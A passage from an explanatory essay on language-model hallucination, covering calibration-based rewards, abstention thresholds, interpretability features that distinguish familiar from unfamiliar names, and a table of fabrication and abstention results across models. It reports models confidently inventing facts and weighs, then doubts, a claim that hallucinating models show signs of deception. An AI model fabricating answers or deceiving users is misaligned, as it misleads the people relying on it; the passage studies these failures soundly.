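The average reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals the chance of being right $p$, at $p^2$. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets 0.36 on average if it states 60%, and 0.2 if it states 100%. A reward for right answers alone would give it an average of 0.6 whatever confidence it stated. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also has no reason to choose a worse answer just to make its confidence easier to estimate.

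Mehul Damani and colleagues trained models with this kind of reward in 2025. The models' stated confidence became much more accurate, and their answers were no less accurate. Ordinary training on right and wrong answers made stated confidence less accurate.

This reward still favours a guess, because a model that guesses 3 July for a stranger's birthday with a stated confidence of 1 in 365 scores slightly more than zero. A developer has to add a rule, such as replacing any answer below 75% confidence with "I don't know". The developer can then change the threshold without retraining the model.

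The training also depends on outside evidence, because calculating $y$ requires knowing which answers are right. The model needs no document when it later answers a question, but it learned when to abstain by having its earlier answers checked against known correct answers. Abstention therefore still needs an external constraint, but a constraint on past answers can improve the model's behaviour on new questions if they are similar enough to the old ones.

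### Is there an internal signal of ignorance?

A model can abstain selectively only if something inside it differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't. The study of bacteria by Münch and colleagues gives indirect evidence of such a signal. For real species, GPT-4's ratings of its own knowledge tended to be higher when the name had more Google results (rank correlation 0.70). The correlation for GPT-4o-mini was 0.36, and that model rated its knowledge as extensive for 1,391 of the 3,884 species, compared with 111 for GPT-4. Across models, descriptions of the bacteria also tended to be more accurate when stated confidence was higher.

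In 2024, Javier Ferrando and colleagues looked for the signal directly in Google's Gemma 2 models. They studied "features", patterns of activity inside a network that respond to a particular concept. Some features were active for athletes, films, songs and cities the model had information about, and others were active for unfamiliar names. Strengthening an "unknown" feature could make the model decline to answer a question about a familiar name, while strengthening a "known" feature could make it invent facts about an unfamiliar one.

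Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default. If the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppress these default features and the model answers. If it is about the made-up name Michael Batkin, the default features stay active and the model declines. When the researchers switched on the features for familiar names, the model answered that Batkin was a chess player.

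These interventions show that the features affect the answer, which a classifier that only reads the network's activity can't show. They also suggest how a false answer arises without intervention. A name can be familiar enough to suppress the default refusal even though the model never learned the fact in question, so the model gives an answer that is plausible under its prior. DeepSeek-V3's training data may well have included many research papers with Kalai's name but no date of birth, though nobody has tested whether this is why the model answered.

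This account fits the results for larger models in *KGHaluBench* (2026). The share of responses that showed no basic grasp of the subject fell from 54.75% for models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to 11.91% for large commercial ones. Errors of detail fell much less. As models grow, they recognise more names, and more of their remaining errors concern things they partly know. The account also explains why models reject invented papers but guess about obscure ones. The signal tracks whether a name is familiar, but to abstain well, a model needs a signal of whether it knows the particular fact.

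Scott Alexander makes the stronger claim that hallucinating models show signs of deception, but he cites no study for it in his Astral Codex Ten essay. Even if he is right about the signs, a feature that responds to lies in text might also respond to fiction, bluffing or doubt, so its activity wouldn't show that the model was trying to mislead anyone. Alexander concedes that the model has no better answer to hide. The experiments on familiar and unfamiliar names support the more modest claim that a model can contain information about what it doesn't know and still give an answer.

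### Evidence and abstention together

Where an answer exists and the model can find and read it, evidence helps more than abstention because it replaces false answers with right ones. Abstention matters most when search can't supply an answer, as with unlisted birthdays, invented bacteria and facts missing from a document. Neither remedy is enough when the model misreads a page that contains the answer. Abstaining would avoid the false statement, but the user still wouldn't get the answer.

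The table sorts the main results by whether the model had evidence and how well it abstained compared with other models. "With evidence" means the model had search or documents, even if they did not contain the answer. GPT-5-thinking is listed under poor abstention because it rarely abstained without search.

| | Without evidence | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Good abstention** | GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA: 22% right, 26% wrong. GPT-5-nano on invented bacteria: 0.5% fabricated. GPT-6 Astra with search broken: a tenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate. | GLM-4.5 with documents: 96.7% right on facts present, 2.1% fabricated on facts absent. Grok 4 on false premises: 70% right. |
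| **Poor abstention** | o4-mini on SimpleQA: 24% right, 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking on SimpleQA: 55% right, 40% wrong. Llama-3.2-3B on invented bacteria: 92% fabricated. | GPT-5-thinking on SimpleQA: 95.1% right, at most 4.9% wrong. Llama-3.1-70B with documents: 86.3% right on facts present, 38.8% fabricated on facts absent. GPT-5 on false premises: 19% right. |
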